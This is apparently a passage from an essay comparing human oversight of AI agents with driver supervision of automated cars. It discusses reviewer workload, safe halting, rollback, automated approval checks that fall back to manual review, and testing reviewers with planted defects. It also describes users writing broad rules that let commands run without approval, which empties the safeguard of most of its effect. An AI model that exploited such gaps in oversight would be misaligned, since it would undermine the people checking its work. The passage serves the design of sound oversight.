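None of these replies justifies blaming an overseer for errors they could not have caught. In the hiring example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a recruiter might have the authority to overrule a score but no explanation of it. It would be unfair to hold that recruiter responsible for failing to spot that the software had marked someone down for their accent, but reasonable to ask why the employer bought a system that nobody there could check.

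In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving people more authority as the risk of a task rises. AI would handle routine tasks alone, make suggestions under supervision in moderately risky ones, and only assist when the stakes are high, as in surgery. This puts people in charge where mistakes do the most harm, but the risk of a task doesn't indicate how well a person can judge it. Liu and Xu also require that people understand the system and can intervene effectively, and an employer would have to check that both conditions hold before relying on the scheme.

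### Where the comparison fails

A carmaker can define a driving system's operational design domain, but the user of a general agent may request almost anything. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions that might follow. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want AI systems in general to have such domains. Defining one is easier for a hiring tool than for an agent with access to someone's files, email and bank account. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Developers could therefore set a narrow domain for an agent that can do far more.

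A car also has a known safe state, which is stopped somewhere out of the way. Halting an agent may not be safe. If it is moving customer records between two databases, stopping halfway could leave some customers in both and others in neither. Article 14's stop button works only if engineers have already decided what a safe halt would be.

In other respects, mistakes are easier to prevent or reverse in software than in driving. A driver may have seconds to prevent a collision and cannot undo one, while a software reviewer can often take hours and a developer can often restore yesterday's code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents offer checkpoints and rollback, so that users don't have to catch every problem before they approve an action. Some actions still can't be undone, such as sending a payment or publishing private data.

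The extra time helps only if reviewers can use it. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 tasks a day like those in the experiment with silent defects. At 10.8 minutes each, the average for participants who caught the defect, the work takes 7.2 hours. If the load doubles, the work no longer fits in a working day, even though no single task has a deadline. Software errors can also be harder to recognise than road hazards. Almost anyone who is looking can see a lorry, but finding a wrong refund rule may take an expert.

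### Design ideas that carry over

The argument for a clear division between driver and car also applies to AI agents. An agent could do reversible work in a separate copy of a project without asking permission for each step, and a person would make the few decisions that cannot be undone instead of approving hundreds of requests. Anthropic similarly advises people who use its automated check to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

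A safe default is easier to provide for many agents than for cars, because an agent that receives no answer can usually wait, while a car has to find somewhere to stop. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is much like a takeover request to someone who has not been following the work, except that it has no deadline.

Waiting takes time, though, and people find ways to avoid it. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Like drivers who rest a hand on the wheel to prevent warnings, they had kept the safeguard but removed most of its effect. Designers who want people to keep a safe default have to make interruptions rare enough to tolerate.

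Employers can test the overseer as well as the machine, and more safely than carmakers can. A company can plant a known defect in a copy of its code and see whether the reviewer finds it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use it to judge performance.

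The tests would also have to include correct work, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. They would need to be fairly large, because if a reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share they catch runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. A company could get a firmer answer by pooling results from many reviewers and comparing different workloads. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors at 40 changes a day than at 20, the company should give them fewer changes, because more training would not give them more time.
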